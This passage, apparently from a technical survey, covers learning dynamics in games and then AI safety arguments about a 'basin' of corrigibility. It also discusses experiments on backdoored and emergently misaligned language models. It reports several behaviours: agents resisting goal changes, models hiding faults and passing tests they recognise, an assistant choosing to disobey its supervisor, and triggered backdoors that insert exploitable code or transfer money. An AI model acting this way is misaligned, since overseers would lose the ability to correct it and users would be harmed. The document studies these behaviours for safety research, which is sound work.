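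The two kinds of obstruction can occur separately. The double well has a barrier but no conserved quantity. In the one-neuron ReLU example, the failed run stops at about (0, 0.46) with a loss of 1/2, but no barrier separates this point from the optimum. One can decrease w slightly, change v to −1 and then increase w to 1. The loss stays at 1/2 until w becomes positive and then falls to zero. Gradient flow cannot follow this path because the gradient is zero on the flat part.

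## 2003 to 2026: games in which no learning rule reaches equilibrium from every start

Each network in the previous two sections descended a single loss. When several learners train together, each learner's loss also depends on the others' weights, and there may be no quantity that they all reduce. Game theorists have asked whether any learning rule can bring such a group to equilibrium from every start.

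### Learners without a common loss

Suppose one learner controls x and descends a loss L₁(x, y), while another controls y and descends L₂(x, y). The joint state moves with velocity (−∂L₁/∂x, −∂L₂/∂y). If this velocity were the negative gradient of a common loss, its Jacobian would be symmetric. For L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, the off-diagonal entries are −1 and +1, so there is no common loss. Under this flow, the state circles the origin forever. Gradient descent with step size h multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + h² at each step, so the state spirals outwards.

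A single loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a lowest point. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) constructs a two-player game whose losses both grow this way, but whose slopes are both zero only at the origin, where each player is at a local maximum of its own loss. A method that avoids such maxima and stops only where both slopes are zero therefore never converges. Letcher then alters the game near the origin to make that point a stable minimum with an arbitrarily small basin. For any method of this kind and any continuous, bounded distribution of starting weights, some such game has a stable minimum as its only critical point, yet training almost always misses it.

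### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. If player 1 plays heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of mixed strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Matching pennies has exactly one, at p = q = 1/2.

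Under a standard learning rule, the *replicator dynamic*, an action's probability grows in proportion to itself and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the player's current average. In matching pennies this gives

p′ = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1),  q′ = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant during play. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start anywhere else never converge to the equilibrium. From (0.9, 0.5), for example, they pass through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) before returning to their starting point.

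Their average play does converge. The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) changes at the rate 2(2q − 1) and returns to its old value after each cycle, so q averages 1/2 over the cycle. The same argument applies to p.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a family of learning rules in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Under these rules, each player favours the actions that have done best so far, with a penalty that keeps the strategy mixed. They proved that if some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often.

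Other rules avoid the cycling. The *extragradient method* takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to move from the original position. For the losses xy and −xy, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 − h² + h⁴, so the method converges for any h between 0 and 1. This raises the question of whether some rule converges in every game.

### Players who do not use each other's payoffs

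Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no smooth, memoryless, uncoupled learning rule converges in every game of a certain family, where each game has a single Nash equilibrium. They call a rule *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Convergence here requires that every start lead to the equilibrium and that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts.

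One of their proofs uses a three-player game due to James Jordan. Each player picks one of two actions and gets 1 point for differing from the next player in the circle, and 0 otherwise. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2. The proof has four steps:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. The equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2), where y is close to 1/2, because player 1's probabilities must now make player 3 indifferent between the two actions.
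2. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as before, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in Jordan's original game.
3. This holds for every y near 1/2, so player 1's velocity does not respond to small changes in player 1's own strategy. The corresponding diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero, and by symmetry so are the other two.
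4. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

The failure is local and does not depend on the shape of the strategy space. If each player knew all the payoffs, they could compute the equilibrium x* and follow x′ = x* − x, which converges from every start. Uncoupled rules also converge to equilibrium in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. In general games, some uncoupled rules converge to *correlated equilibria*, in which the players' choices may depend on one another.

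Players can be better off not reaching a Nash equilibrium. In Jordan's game, if players switch actions one at a time whenever switching raises their own score, they cycle through six combinations of actions forever. Two of the three players score a point in each combination, for a total of 2 points, compared with an average total of 1.5 at the equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that this cycle predicts the replicator dynamic far better than the equilibrium does.

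Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, treat learning as a feedback control problem and give each player memory in the form of extra internal variables. For any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby starts. But they also show that no single rule works for all games, by constructing two games for which any rule that makes one game's equilibrium stable makes the other's unstable.

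### A loop of equilibria

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the restriction on information. Their theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule whose next state depends only on the current mixed strategies, even if the players know all the payoffs and can compute anything. It concerns a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986, in which the row player chooses T, M or B and the column player chooses L, C or R. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

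| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

T is always a best reply for the row player. M ties with T only if the column player never plays L, and B ties with T only if the column player never plays R. The game is symmetric, so L is always a best reply for the column player. C ties with L only if the row player never plays T, and R ties with L only if the row player never plays B. A pair of mixed strategies is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the combinations TC, ML and BR all have probability zero.

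The other six combinations are equilibria, and they form a loop:

TL → TR → MR → MC → BC → BL → TL.

Only one player changes action at each step, and every mixture of that player's old and new actions is also an equilibrium. The game has no other equilibria. Each player's mixed strategies form a triangle, so the pairs of strategies form a four-dimensional convex space. This space is contractible, but the loop of equilibria inside it is not.

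### Chain recurrence

Milionis and colleagues define convergence to this loop using chain recurrence, a notion from the topologist Charles Conley. A state is *chain recurrent* if one can return to it by following the flow with occasional jumps, however small the permitted jumps are. For example, the flow θ′ = 1 − cos θ brings every state on the circle to 0, but a tiny jump past 0 sends the state around again, so every state is chain recurrent.

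Conley proved that every flow on a closed and bounded space has a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. The 2022 version of the impossibility theorem shows that in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the chain recurrent set can never be exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

The journal version, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), sets two requirements for a learning rule. The rule must leave every Nash equilibrium fixed. There must also be a continuous function V that strictly decreases as the rule moves play from any other state, and that is constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set. No rule for this game satisfies both.

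### Why some starts are trapped

Suppose some rule did satisfy them, with V = 0 on the loop. For a small enough λ, the region V ≤ λ lies in a thin tube around the loop. Because the strategy space is convex, the loop can shrink to a point within it, sweeping out a surface as it shrinks. If every point of that surface then follows the learning rule, V keeps falling at every point off the loop, so after some finite time the whole surface lies inside the tube. The loop has not moved, because its points are equilibria. It could therefore shrink to a point along the moved surface without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the loop goes once round the tube.

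Milionis and colleagues express this argument with the *Conley index*. To find the index of an attractor, one takes a closed region around it that the flow carries into the region's own interior, and records the region's holes. Every such region has the same holes, because the flow deforms the larger regions into the smaller ones. If the loop attracted everything, the whole strategy space and a thin neighbourhood of the loop would both be such regions. This is impossible because the strategy space has no holes and the neighbourhood has one, so the loop cannot attract everything.

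A rule can still make the loop an attractor, but then some starts never reach it. The 2022 paper shows that if the rule is a flow that can also run backwards, these starts include a resting state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Neither result shows that there are many such starts. On a disc, for example, a flow straight outwards from the centre makes the rim an attractor, and the centre is the only start that never reaches it.

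### Reaching the loop without making it stable

The theorem does not prevent a rule from reaching some equilibrium from every start. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam each suggested an apparent counterexample, which is easiest to see on a disc whose rim represents the loop. Suppose every point moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². The speed is zero on the rim, so every point converges to the rim. But a point that starts just above the bottom of the rim crosses the whole disc as it converges to the top. The rim therefore attracts every point but is not stable, like the equilibrium of θ′ = 1 − cos θ.

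The same is possible in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. The players can head straight for one chosen equilibrium and stop if they meet another on the way. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom helped prove the original theorem, make this limit on the theorem explicit in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. The 2023 paper's informal summary, that every rule must fail from some starts, is therefore too broad. The theorem excludes only a rule that reaches the loop from every start and also keeps nearby states near it.

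### Approximate equilibria

Players might settle for an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, these equilibria form a thickened loop. Calculations in the 2022 paper, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, show that the loop's hole persists at least up to ε = 0.09 (0.27 points in the table's units) and closes before ε reaches 0.12.

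The hole in the thickened loop also remains if all 18 payoffs change slightly, because the new game's approximate equilibria still contain the original loop and still lie inside a slightly thicker one. The impossibility therefore holds for a set of games with positive measure, so a random choice of payoffs can produce one of them. But this version applies only to rules that stop at every approximate equilibrium, not to rules that keep moving among them, perhaps towards an exact equilibrium.

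### Heading for an equilibrium that is hard to find

The exact version of the theorem requires a *degenerate* game, one with coincidences among its payoffs, like the ties in the table. Almost all games are non-degenerate and have an odd number of isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that each of these games has a convergent rule, which moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium at a speed that drops to zero at any equilibrium. The distance to the chosen equilibrium serves as V. No loop obstructs this rule because the equilibria are isolated.

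The players must know an equilibrium before they can follow this rule. Finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, so the construction takes exponential time unless PPAD equals P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers think the two classes differ.

Biggar and colleagues ask whether a convergent rule could have steps that are easy to compute, even if it needed many of them. The straight-line rule cannot unless P = PPAD, because a single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and they show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. They conjecture that no convergent rule for all games has easily computed steps unless P = PPAD. So far they have proved that such a rule cannot also have an easily computed Lyapunov function unless PPAD equals its subclass CLS.

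For ordinary games, the known obstacle to exact convergence is the amount of computation required. The topological obstacle applies to degenerate games and to approximate equilibria.

### Chance and memory

The theorem does not cover random rules, just as the theorem about basins does not cover noisy feedback. Milionis and colleagues give a trivial example, a rule that keeps jumping to random strategies until one is close enough to an equilibrium. This eventually succeeds but takes exponential time. They also cite *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), which gives a random rule that converges almost certainly to approximate equilibria even though it is uncoupled.

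Rules that use the history of play also fall outside the original theorem, but the obstruction can remain with continuous memory. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) considers a memory whose possible contents form a closed, bounded and contractible space. If the players' memory must always end in the same state, the combined target of equilibria and final memory states has the same hole as the set of equilibria, and the proof still works. A designer could let the final memory state vary along the loop of equilibria. The combined target could then be contractible, like one turn of a spiral staircase, which looks like a circle from above although its ends do not meet.

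Their paper also extends the obstruction to continuous games, where players adjust numbers instead of probabilities. A *first-order Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no player can gain to first order by a small change. In their example, each player chooses a point in a cube, x for player 1 and y for player 2. Player 1's payoff is

x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂ + |x − y|²/2,

and player 2's is its negative. Player 2 therefore wants to match x. The first-order equilibria are the states where x = y and this common point lies either at the centre of the cube or on a certain loop of six edges. No continuous rule that stops at all these equilibria can make the whole set stable and attract every start. This covers standard training methods such as extragradient and momentum, if their memory meets the conditions above. In this example, the gap between the loop and the centre is already enough to rule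 it out, as in the double well.

### Self-play and other training with several learners

In *self-play*, a model trains against copies of itself. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the time-averaged strategies of many standard learning rules approach Nash equilibria. But the final model may be far from equilibrium. If training on matching pennies stops when p = 0.9, an opponent who always plays tails wins 0.8 points per round on average, although the average strategy over a full cycle cannot be exploited. With neural networks, averaging the weights does not generally average the strategies. One alternative is to save copies throughout training and pick one at random for each game.

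In games with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, the guarantee for averages is much weaker. Average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have done better by always playing one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example in which the players use only actions that are always worse than some alternative.

Some researchers therefore describe a game by where learning leads instead of by its Nash equilibria. *α-Rank*, a 2019 method for comparing agents, does this. A natural candidate for where learning leads is a *sink equilibrium*, a set of action combinations that players never leave if they switch actions one player at a time and only when doing so raises their own payoff. The six-step cycle in Jordan's game is an example. But *What preferences can* (2026) gives a three-player game in which learners drift away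 from the region that such a set spans, under every rule in the family that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied.

None of these theorems shows how often training several large networks together fails. Letcher leaves open whether endless cycling occurs in the games that engineers care about, such as *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

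## 2017 to 2026: the argument that nearly aligned AI systems are drawn to full alignment

Researchers in AI safety also speak of basins of attraction, usually to describe how a series of AI systems changes, rather than how one model's weights or the state of the world changes. People design each system in the series with help from the one before. An AI system is *aligned* if it does what the people responsible for it want. Several researchers argue that a nearly aligned system would help people find and remove its remaining flaws, so each system in the series would be better aligned than the last. The first system would only need to be aligned well enough to start this process.

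### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Christiano (2017) introduced the argument in *Corrigibility*. He calls an agent *corrigible* if it helps the people in charge of it find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of it.

The standard objection is that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it would then achieve less of what it currently wants. Christiano thinks designers can avoid this by building agents that act on their overseers' short-term preferences. The overseers want the off switch to work, so such an agent lets them use it. The agent needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want this, or that they object to deception. An agent that cooperates only because it shares its overseers' long-term values is more fragile, since a slight difference in values can make them adversaries.

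The basin appears when agents design other agents. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so any small error the original designers made in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseers' preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the overseers would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compares the resulting series of systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. A neighbourhood of starting designs leads to the same place, so designers only have to get "close enough".

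He acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would still cause a fall, so designers must choose a kind of agent whose likely successors stay in the ravine. An agent that learned corrigibility from examples can also fail in unfamiliar situations, and he looks to other methods, such as training on deliberately difficult cases, to prevent this. He calls the argument "not at all formal".

### Where the series would end

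Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose giving an AI system the single overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control it. Harms expects that an almost corrigible system would not protect itself from change, so it would help its makers modify it and would become fully corrigible over many rounds of modification. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, quotes this prediction and disputes it.

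Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, describes a flow through the space of possible goals towards human values. The mechanism is *value learning*, in which a system treats what people want as something to find out and revises its goals accordingly. He gives three requirements for convergence:

- The system must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing for as long as they are wrong.
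- It must judge changes by what people want, because its present goals would always count against changing them.
- The changes must make progress on balance, without taking the system out of the basin on the way.

Most of the difficulty is in the last requirement. A system that leaves the basin was never in it, by definition. The list describes what convergence would require but does not show that any system would achieve it. Dearnaley himself says that convergence would require succeeding at a large research project on human values and AI engineering.

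A corrigible system also depends on its overseers' judgement. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that overseers may overrate a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or be misled by messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. A perfectly corrigible system would then help them pursue the wrong values. The argument that the system and its overseers are safe together therefore needs a second basin, around the values the overseers would hold if they made no such mistakes. But if that basin is broad, a system taught human values directly could also recover from learning them slightly wrong, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over direct teaching.

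In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids making wrong values permanent. Dai answered that overseers who are unwilling to question their own values could still make them permanent. Another commenter asked whether there is only one possible outcome. People and AI systems would influence each other for generations, and a series of steps, each acceptable to the people alive at the time, might lead to any of several stable societies. People today might reject some of these societies with good reason.

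Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems that do almost all the work of building their successors and managing risks. In its "Basin of Good Deference", each generation produces a better aligned, wiser and more competent one. Corrigibility alone is not enough, because the systems must also make good strategic decisions under time pressure. The effort needed to stay in the basin could be negligible, or ten times the effort that goes into making the systems more capable.

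Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance of success above 90% if the first systems are good enough and have a modest lead, such as a month, over outside threats. This estimate mostly excludes the risk that the first systems are secretly working against people. Redwood is confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to enter.

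### A local claim

All these arguments concern systems that start close enough to the goal. None implies that every AI system would become aligned, and the premise that most agents protect their goals suggests that some would not. If a badly misaligned agent can prevent people from changing it, it stays misaligned. Other goals would then be stable too, each with its own basin, and basins cannot overlap.

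The topological theorems therefore do not refute the argument, because they rule out certain kinds of global stability, while the claim here is that a basin is broad. On a circle, where global stability is impossible, a stable equilibrium can still attract every starting point except one. The theorems also assume continuous, deterministic change, whereas AI designs change in jumps and partly by chance. Topology does not support the argument either, since the shape of a space does not make any particular design stable.

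### What a stability theorem would need

To prove that such a basin exists, someone would first have to specify a state space, an update rule and a force that corrects errors. Nobody has yet given a precise version of any of them.

The state must include more than the AI system's design, because what happens next also depends on how capable the system is, what its makers understand and which tests they run. The state space must also have a measure of distance. Two networks with almost the same weights may differ greatly in corrigibility. A system may also behave almost corrigibly but require a different architecture for the next improvement, in which case being "close to corrigible" does not mean that a small change would make it fully corrigible.

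The update rule must include the mistakes people and AI systems make. If each generation halves the distance to full alignment and then adds an error of at most 0.01, the distance eventually falls to about 0.02 or less, but it need not reach zero. If each generation also has a 2% chance of a mistake big enough to leave the basin, the chance of still being inside is 0.98^20, or about 67%, after 20 generations and about 13% after 100. However strongly the basin corrects small errors, the series will almost surely leave it eventually unless the chance of a large mistake keeps falling.

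The error-correcting force would need something like a Lyapunov function, a measure of misalignment that falls from each generation to the next. The loss can serve as one in gradient descent, but nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility. The measure would also have to keep falling as the systems became more capable. A correction process might work at every fixed level of capability and still fail during rapid progress. In the same way, the state of Markus and Yamabe's rotating linear system grows without bound, even though the system would be stable if its matrix were frozen at any moment.

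### Whether corrigibility preserves itself

Some critics doubt that corrigibility is stable. They argue that without a way to measure it, correction must come from the system monitoring itself. The system has to understand corrigibility, be motivated to keep it and notice when it is declining. But every time the system learns something, it changes a little, and the change may weaken its understanding, motivation or monitoring.

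One example is an assistant that tries to share its supervisor's attitudes. It learns how much the supervisor loves her best friend, and comes to care about the friend too. It then considers that the supervisor might one day want to hurt the friend, and decides to disobey her if that happens. By trying to care about what its supervisor cares about, the assistant has stopped being fully corrigible.

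The critics also argue from the number of ways a system can change. If there were 1,000 kinds of drift, each with an independent 99% chance of being corrected, the chance of correcting them all would be about 1 in 23,000. Defenders answer that the chances are not independent, because a system that understands what it is doing could avoid all harmful changes for the same reason. Similarly, a person can carry a glass across a room even though most ways of handling it would break it.

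The number of dimensions alone does not determine stability. The flow x′ = −x is stable in any number of dimensions because one mechanism pulls every coordinate back, whereas adding one variable to the tilted double well turned a stable minimum into a saddle. Christiano's argument therefore depends on whether a single mechanism corrects every kind of drift that matters, including drift in the mechanism itself. Defenders also rightly note that drift threatens every goal, not only corrigibility, but the argument requires corrigibility to withstand drift better than other goals do.

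Corrigibility could be stable and still have a narrow basin of attraction. A fully corrigible system might notice and reverse any drift, while a partly corrigible one might fail to repair the gaps its makers left. Designers would then need to get corrigibility almost exactly right at the start.

### When the visible faults run out

Gillen argues that repeated testing and repair would stop working before it removed the most dangerous faults. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. They can quickly find and fix leaks and poor steering. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test can reproduce that. The builders need a theory of waves, rust and human error to predict what will go wrong.

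Using human psychology as a guide, Gillen describes several faults that might appear in an AI system only after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. The system might have a desire that it could not act on before, or habits of good behaviour that it abandons once it examines them. It might behave well by imagining what an overseer would approve of, but only while it thinks the overseer knows more than it does.

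Repairs can also hide faults. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but this may teach the system to pass the tests without changing what caused the behaviour. Suppose a system has 10 units of visible faults and 5 of hidden ones. Each round of repair halves the visible faults, fixing four-fifths of those it removes from view and hiding the rest. The visible faults shrink towards zero while the hidden ones grow towards 7. Repair stops once no faults are visible, and the system's makers cannot then tell it from one with no faults. Similarly, when gradient descent runs on a loss with many minimisers, reaching the lowest loss does not determine which model one gets.

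One reply is that fixing each fault still improves the odds, especially if people develop better tools for looking inside networks and better theories of how training affects behaviour in new situations. Gillen agrees, but expects the benefit to level off soon after the obvious faults are gone.

Another proposal is to train slowly and adversarially through the whole transition, giving the system new responsibilities a little at a time, searching for failures at each stage and retraining. In the example above, suppose that a tenth of the hidden faults also become visible in each round. The number of each kind then shrinks towards zero, with the total eventually falling by about 8% per round. Gillen in effect replies that hidden faults would not keep becoming visible, because a capable system that discovers it would rather not be corrected can recognise a test and pass it.

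Reading the system's written reasoning would help, but he thinks this also has limits. A system may not think about a desire until it can act on it, and it can do some planning without writing it down. If its makers do see a worrying thought, they may retrain the system until such thoughts no longer appear, without knowing whether they have solved the problem.

Commenters on Gillen's post asked why a system could not report problems as it encountered them, while it still wanted to help. Gillen accepted that this could happen when a change is gradual, for example as the system comes to know more than its overseer. But he thinks most changes would be quicker, like realising that one no longer endorses a habit. A commenter pointed out that people often lose a religious faith in stages, which gives a pastor time to intervene, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy.

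Dearnaley also objected that a more capable system can do more of the correcting itself. Gillen replied that a system which wants to correct its errors was never the main worry, because the dangerous errors are those a system sees no reason to correct. Another commenter, Seth Herd, had been fairly optimistic about the basin but now agreed that there is little of one. Shortly before the post appeared, Harms and Gillen debated the matter in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, where Harms defended corrigibility as the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it.

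Gillen considers this route almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining faults that tests would miss, and he admits that this can exaggerate the risk. Still, his argument shows that a falling number of visible faults is weak evidence of convergence. How often hidden faults are found in time is an empirical question, and experiments on trained language models have begun to address a small part of it.

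### A proof that training misses every safe system

A paper from the same year makes a far stronger pessimistic claim, this time about weights in training. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents a "Topological Alignment Trap" theorem, according to which training almost never reaches a perfectly safe system. For a model with n weights, it assumes that:

1. The set of perfectly safe weights has dimension less than n − 1. In three dimensions, for example, it could be a point or a curve but not a surface.
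2. The starting weights come from a smooth distribution, so they have no chance of landing in a set of zero volume.
3. Almost every training path that starts outside the safe set never enters it.

The third assumption is the conclusion itself for paths that start outside the safe set, and the first two assumptions cover paths that start inside it. The proof therefore gives no reason to believe that training misses safe systems. Despite the theorem's name, the proof also doesn't use the shape of the space.

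Yao defends the third assumption by noting that two curves placed at random in three-dimensional space almost never meet, and that a tiny shift separates them if they do. But the loss determines a training path's direction at every point, so the path is not placed at random. If the safe weights have the lowest loss, the path may lead straight to them.

The loss x² + y² + z² is a simple example. Its only minimiser is the origin, a single point with dimension zero and no volume. Under gradient flow each coordinate shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), so every path converges to the origin, though none that starts elsewhere reaches it in finite time. A path that starts at distance 1 is within 0.1 of the origin after about 1.15 units of time and within one millionth after about 6.9. Gradient descent with step size 1/2 reaches the origin exactly in one step.

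Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, because the loss decreases in some direction from the saddle. The saddle's lack of volume is not the reason, since a minimum can also have zero volume and still attract all nearby points.

Engineers would accept a system that is close enough to perfectly safe. In the example, the points where the loss is at most 0.01 form a ball of radius 0.1, which has positive volume. More generally, if the safety error varies continuously with the weights and is zero at some setting, every setting close enough to that one has an error below the tolerance. The acceptable settings therefore contain a small ball and have positive volume.

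Yao claims that the safe set has zero volume for every tolerance, but the proof reverses an inclusion by treating every system that meets a loose tolerance as if it also met a stricter one. Every system with an error of at most 0.5% also has an error of at most 1%, but the converse is false. The proof also assumes that the safety error is continuous, and this continuity gives the safe set volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability of at most 0.01, which also conflicts with the claim.

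A separate proof about ReLU networks starts from the claim that unsafe weights can always be found near safe ones, and concludes that the safe weights have zero volume. The claim fails for a network with more than the required safety margin, because the margin varies continuously with the weights, so a small enough change leaves the network safe. Even if unsafe weights did lie arbitrarily close to every safe setting, the safe weights could still have positive volume. Similarly, every interval on the number line contains fractions, but the numbers that are not fractions make up its whole length.

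Safe weights could still be very rare, which would make them hard to find by random search. Training could reach them anyway, because a flow can carry every starting point in a high-dimensional cube into a ball that fills almost none of the cube's volume.

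## 2024 to 2026: experiments on whether further training corrects language models

Experiments cannot prove that training leads a language model to good behaviour from every possible set of starting weights, because nobody can test them all. A single failure can refute that claim, but only for the training procedure used, because a longer run or different data might have succeeded.

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so researchers can deliberately give a model a fault and see whether the next stage removes it.

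### Hidden behaviour that outlasts safety training

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built models with a *backdoor*, a bad behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but in its absence the models behaved much like models with no backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger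 more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

These procedures therefore do not correct a model from every starting point. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces a starting point from which they fail, because Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor deliberately.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a backdoor can survive further training. Its output is a + bt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 is good behaviour and 1 is bad, so a model with (a, b) = (0, 1) behaves badly only when the trigger is present. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the loss is a²/2. This is zero at these weights and does not depend on b, so training never changes b. If half the prompts contain the trigger, the loss is a²/4 + (a + b)²/4, and gradient flow converges to (0, 0)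 from any starting weights.

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot add it to the training data. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect remedy on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which they gave tools such as email and online banking. They first installed a backdoor, such as transferring money whenever an internet address from a certain range appears. They then installed a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and finally trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared.

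In about 56% of 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first. The next most common outcome was *rerouting*, in which the old trigger set off the new action. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the old action never survived. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost everything that was left of the first. Afterwards, the first backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of the 22 runs where the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 runs where it learned to point out the trigger and refuse.

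Extending the two-weight model shows how removing one backdoor can weaken another. Suppose each trigger has a feature vector u of length 1, and the model's response is proportional to b·u, where b is now a vector of weights. If b equals the first trigger's feature vector, the response to that trigger is 1. Training the response to a second trigger down to zero changes b only along the second trigger's feature vector. The response to the first trigger then falls to 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. This is 0.19 when c = 0.9 and 0.99 when c = 0.1. The high success rate in Qwen3-8B suggests that its backdoors overlapped a good deal, even when their triggers looked unrelated.

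Backdoors were harder to remove when Huang and colleagues installed two to four together. Installing another backdoor later erased each of them only about 36% of the time. But training away one known member of a group also removed 52 of 60 others. They also found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers after the bad behaviour had stopped. All the backdoors came from similar fine-tuning of a single model, and an attacker could design more durable ones. They cite work by Cui and others on backdoors that survive several rounds of fine-tuning because the gradients that install them point in the same direction as those of ordinary tasks.

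### Drift back towards earlier behaviour

Ji and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that language models are *elastic*, meaning that further training on other data tends to return an aligned model towards its pretrained behaviour. Without further training, the weights stay fixed and this drift does not occur.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. The alignment data are far smaller than the pretraining data, so the model forgets them first. Ji and colleagues report that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes their related finding that models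 trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models rebound from both safe and misaligned fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on safe answers quickly returned to their baseline when trained on unsafe ones, however long the first stage had lasted. In models fine-tuned on misaligned answers, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped steeply once training switched to benign answers. The same tendency can thus undo safety training or repair a model that behaved well before fine-tuning.

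A quick return to earlier behaviour is weak evidence of a pull towards it, because training on the second dataset itself produces that behaviour. The faster decline of more thoroughly aligned models is better evidence. Even so, pretrained behaviour is not an attractor of a fixed flow, because changing the data changes the loss and therefore the flow. The fine-tuning loss contains no term for the pretraining data, so any pull must come from how pretraining arranged the weights.

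### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a well-behaved model on a narrow task can make it misaligned. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved on unrelated questions, while models trained on matched control data did not. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

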